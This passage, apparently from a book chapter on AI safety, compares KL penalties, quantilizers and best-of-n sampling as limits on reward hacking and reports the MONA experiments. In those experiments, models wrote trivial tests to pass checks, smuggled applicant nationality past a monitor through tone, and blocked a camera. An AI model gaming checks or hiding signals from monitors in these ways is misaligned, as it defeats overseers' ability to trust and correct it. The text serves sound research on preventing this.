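Developers of language models more often use a softer limit. They subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model's behaviour moves away from a *reference policy*, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average of log(new probability / reference probability) over what the new policy does. The agent then maximises

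average proxy reward − (1/λ) × divergence.

The earlier table of optimisation pressure in the garden shows the best policy for each λ. With a well-chosen λ of 0.5, that policy's average value was −12.8, a little worse than the quantilizer's best. Marklund and colleagues give no method for finding a suitable λ.

A very high proxy reward can outweigh the penalty, whereas a quantilizer uses only the ranking. Suppose a bug gives the border route a proxy reward of +100 instead of −7. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 still crosses the flowers on 0.1% of trips, but with the penalty at λ = 0.5, the robot crosses on practically every trip. The penalty is weakest against very high scores, and many of the recorded exploits scored far above anything the designer expected.

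The penalty also does worse when the belief about the untrained robot is wrong. If that robot crosses the border 1% of the time, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 gives an average value of −16.5, compared with −37.6 for the penalty at λ = 0.5. Carey's theorem may explain this. For harms left out of the reward, the worst-case loss is proportional to the largest factor by which a policy raises any base probability. That factor is at most 10 for the quantilizer and about 9,600 for the penalised robot in the original garden at λ = 2.

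In *best-of-n sampling*, the reference model produces n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score, so no answer becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the reference model. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that, under mild assumptions, this method and the divergence penalty produce nearly the same distribution when answers are very long. But for the two to match, n has to grow exponentially with the length of the answer, which makes the limit too loose to offer any protection.

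Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) object in *MONA* that distance from the reference policy has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. The penalty discourages a brilliant new route across the lawn as much as an equally unusual one across the flowers. They add that a designer who can't see the reward hacking can't easily judge how strong a penalty is needed to prevent it. She also has to believe that the reference policy is safe, because a model that already exploits its graders will incur no penalty for continuing to do so.

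### Approval in place of outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues propose a different limit, which restricts where the agent's long-term plans can come from. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for the reward it makes possible later, so an agent can learn a multi-step plan that nobody would have recommended. The researchers call this *multi-step reward hacking* when the high score requires at least two of the steps.

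Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) reinforces each action only for its immediate reward plus an approval score, so the action gets no credit for later rewards. The approval score is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be, made without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer at the time.

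Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In each, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in how credit passed between steps.

In a programming task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests even if they covered the problem poorly. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. Under MONA, it got a lower measured reward but did better on tests the researchers had kept back. Both versions tried writing trivial tests during training, but only the one with ordinary training learned to rely on them.

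In a loan task, the same model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced a model that conveyed nationality through tone, describing the finances of an English applicant more doubtfully than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures. The monitor flagged almost nothing. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and its decisions stayed the same when the researchers changed the nationality on the form.

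The third setting was a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The designer wanted one box in the hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera and then pushed both in. The MONA agent pushed in one box. When the researchers made the approval scores less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task. Even with very noisy scores, the agent performed well at some planning distance without blocking the camera.

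The overseer must not base her approval on results. In a variation of the loan task, the researchers computed approval by giving the summary to a second, unchanging copy of the model and checking its decision. The agent soon learned to hide nationality in the summary again, because the copy detected it. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a betting market on the agent's success could fail in the same way. Traders might spot the hidden signal, correctly predict a high reward and so raise the approval score.

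MONA does not prevent hacks that take one step. In the programming task, a model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The rainfall robot could also still make up a figure, since that takes only one step. The designer can divide the work into smaller steps, but she has to be able to judge each one. The language-model experiments had only two steps each, while some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident worked for days.

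MONA reduces performance because the agent won't learn good plans that the overseer can't follow. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a MONA agent would have found AlphaGo's Move 37. How much performance the agent loses depends on the overseer's foresight. The researchers prove that MONA would find an optimal policy if her approval matched the true long-run value of each action under the best policy. If her approval matched the value under an expert's policy, the agent would do at least as well as the expert. In January 2025, eighteen months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, which they thought developers could monitor and correct instead.

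MONA relies on the overseer's beliefs about which steps help, so its safety depends on what she is wrong about. The garden designer expects the robot to get stuck at the stone border, so she would give a low score to driving at it. The robot would then never learn to cross the border, even though she still hasn't thought of protecting the flowers.

If each switch takes several steps to have its effect, the supervisor who has mixed up the two switches would do worse. She approves of pressing the left one, so the agent learns to press it and ends up in the unsafe state. Ordinary training with a reward for reaching the safe state would avoid this.
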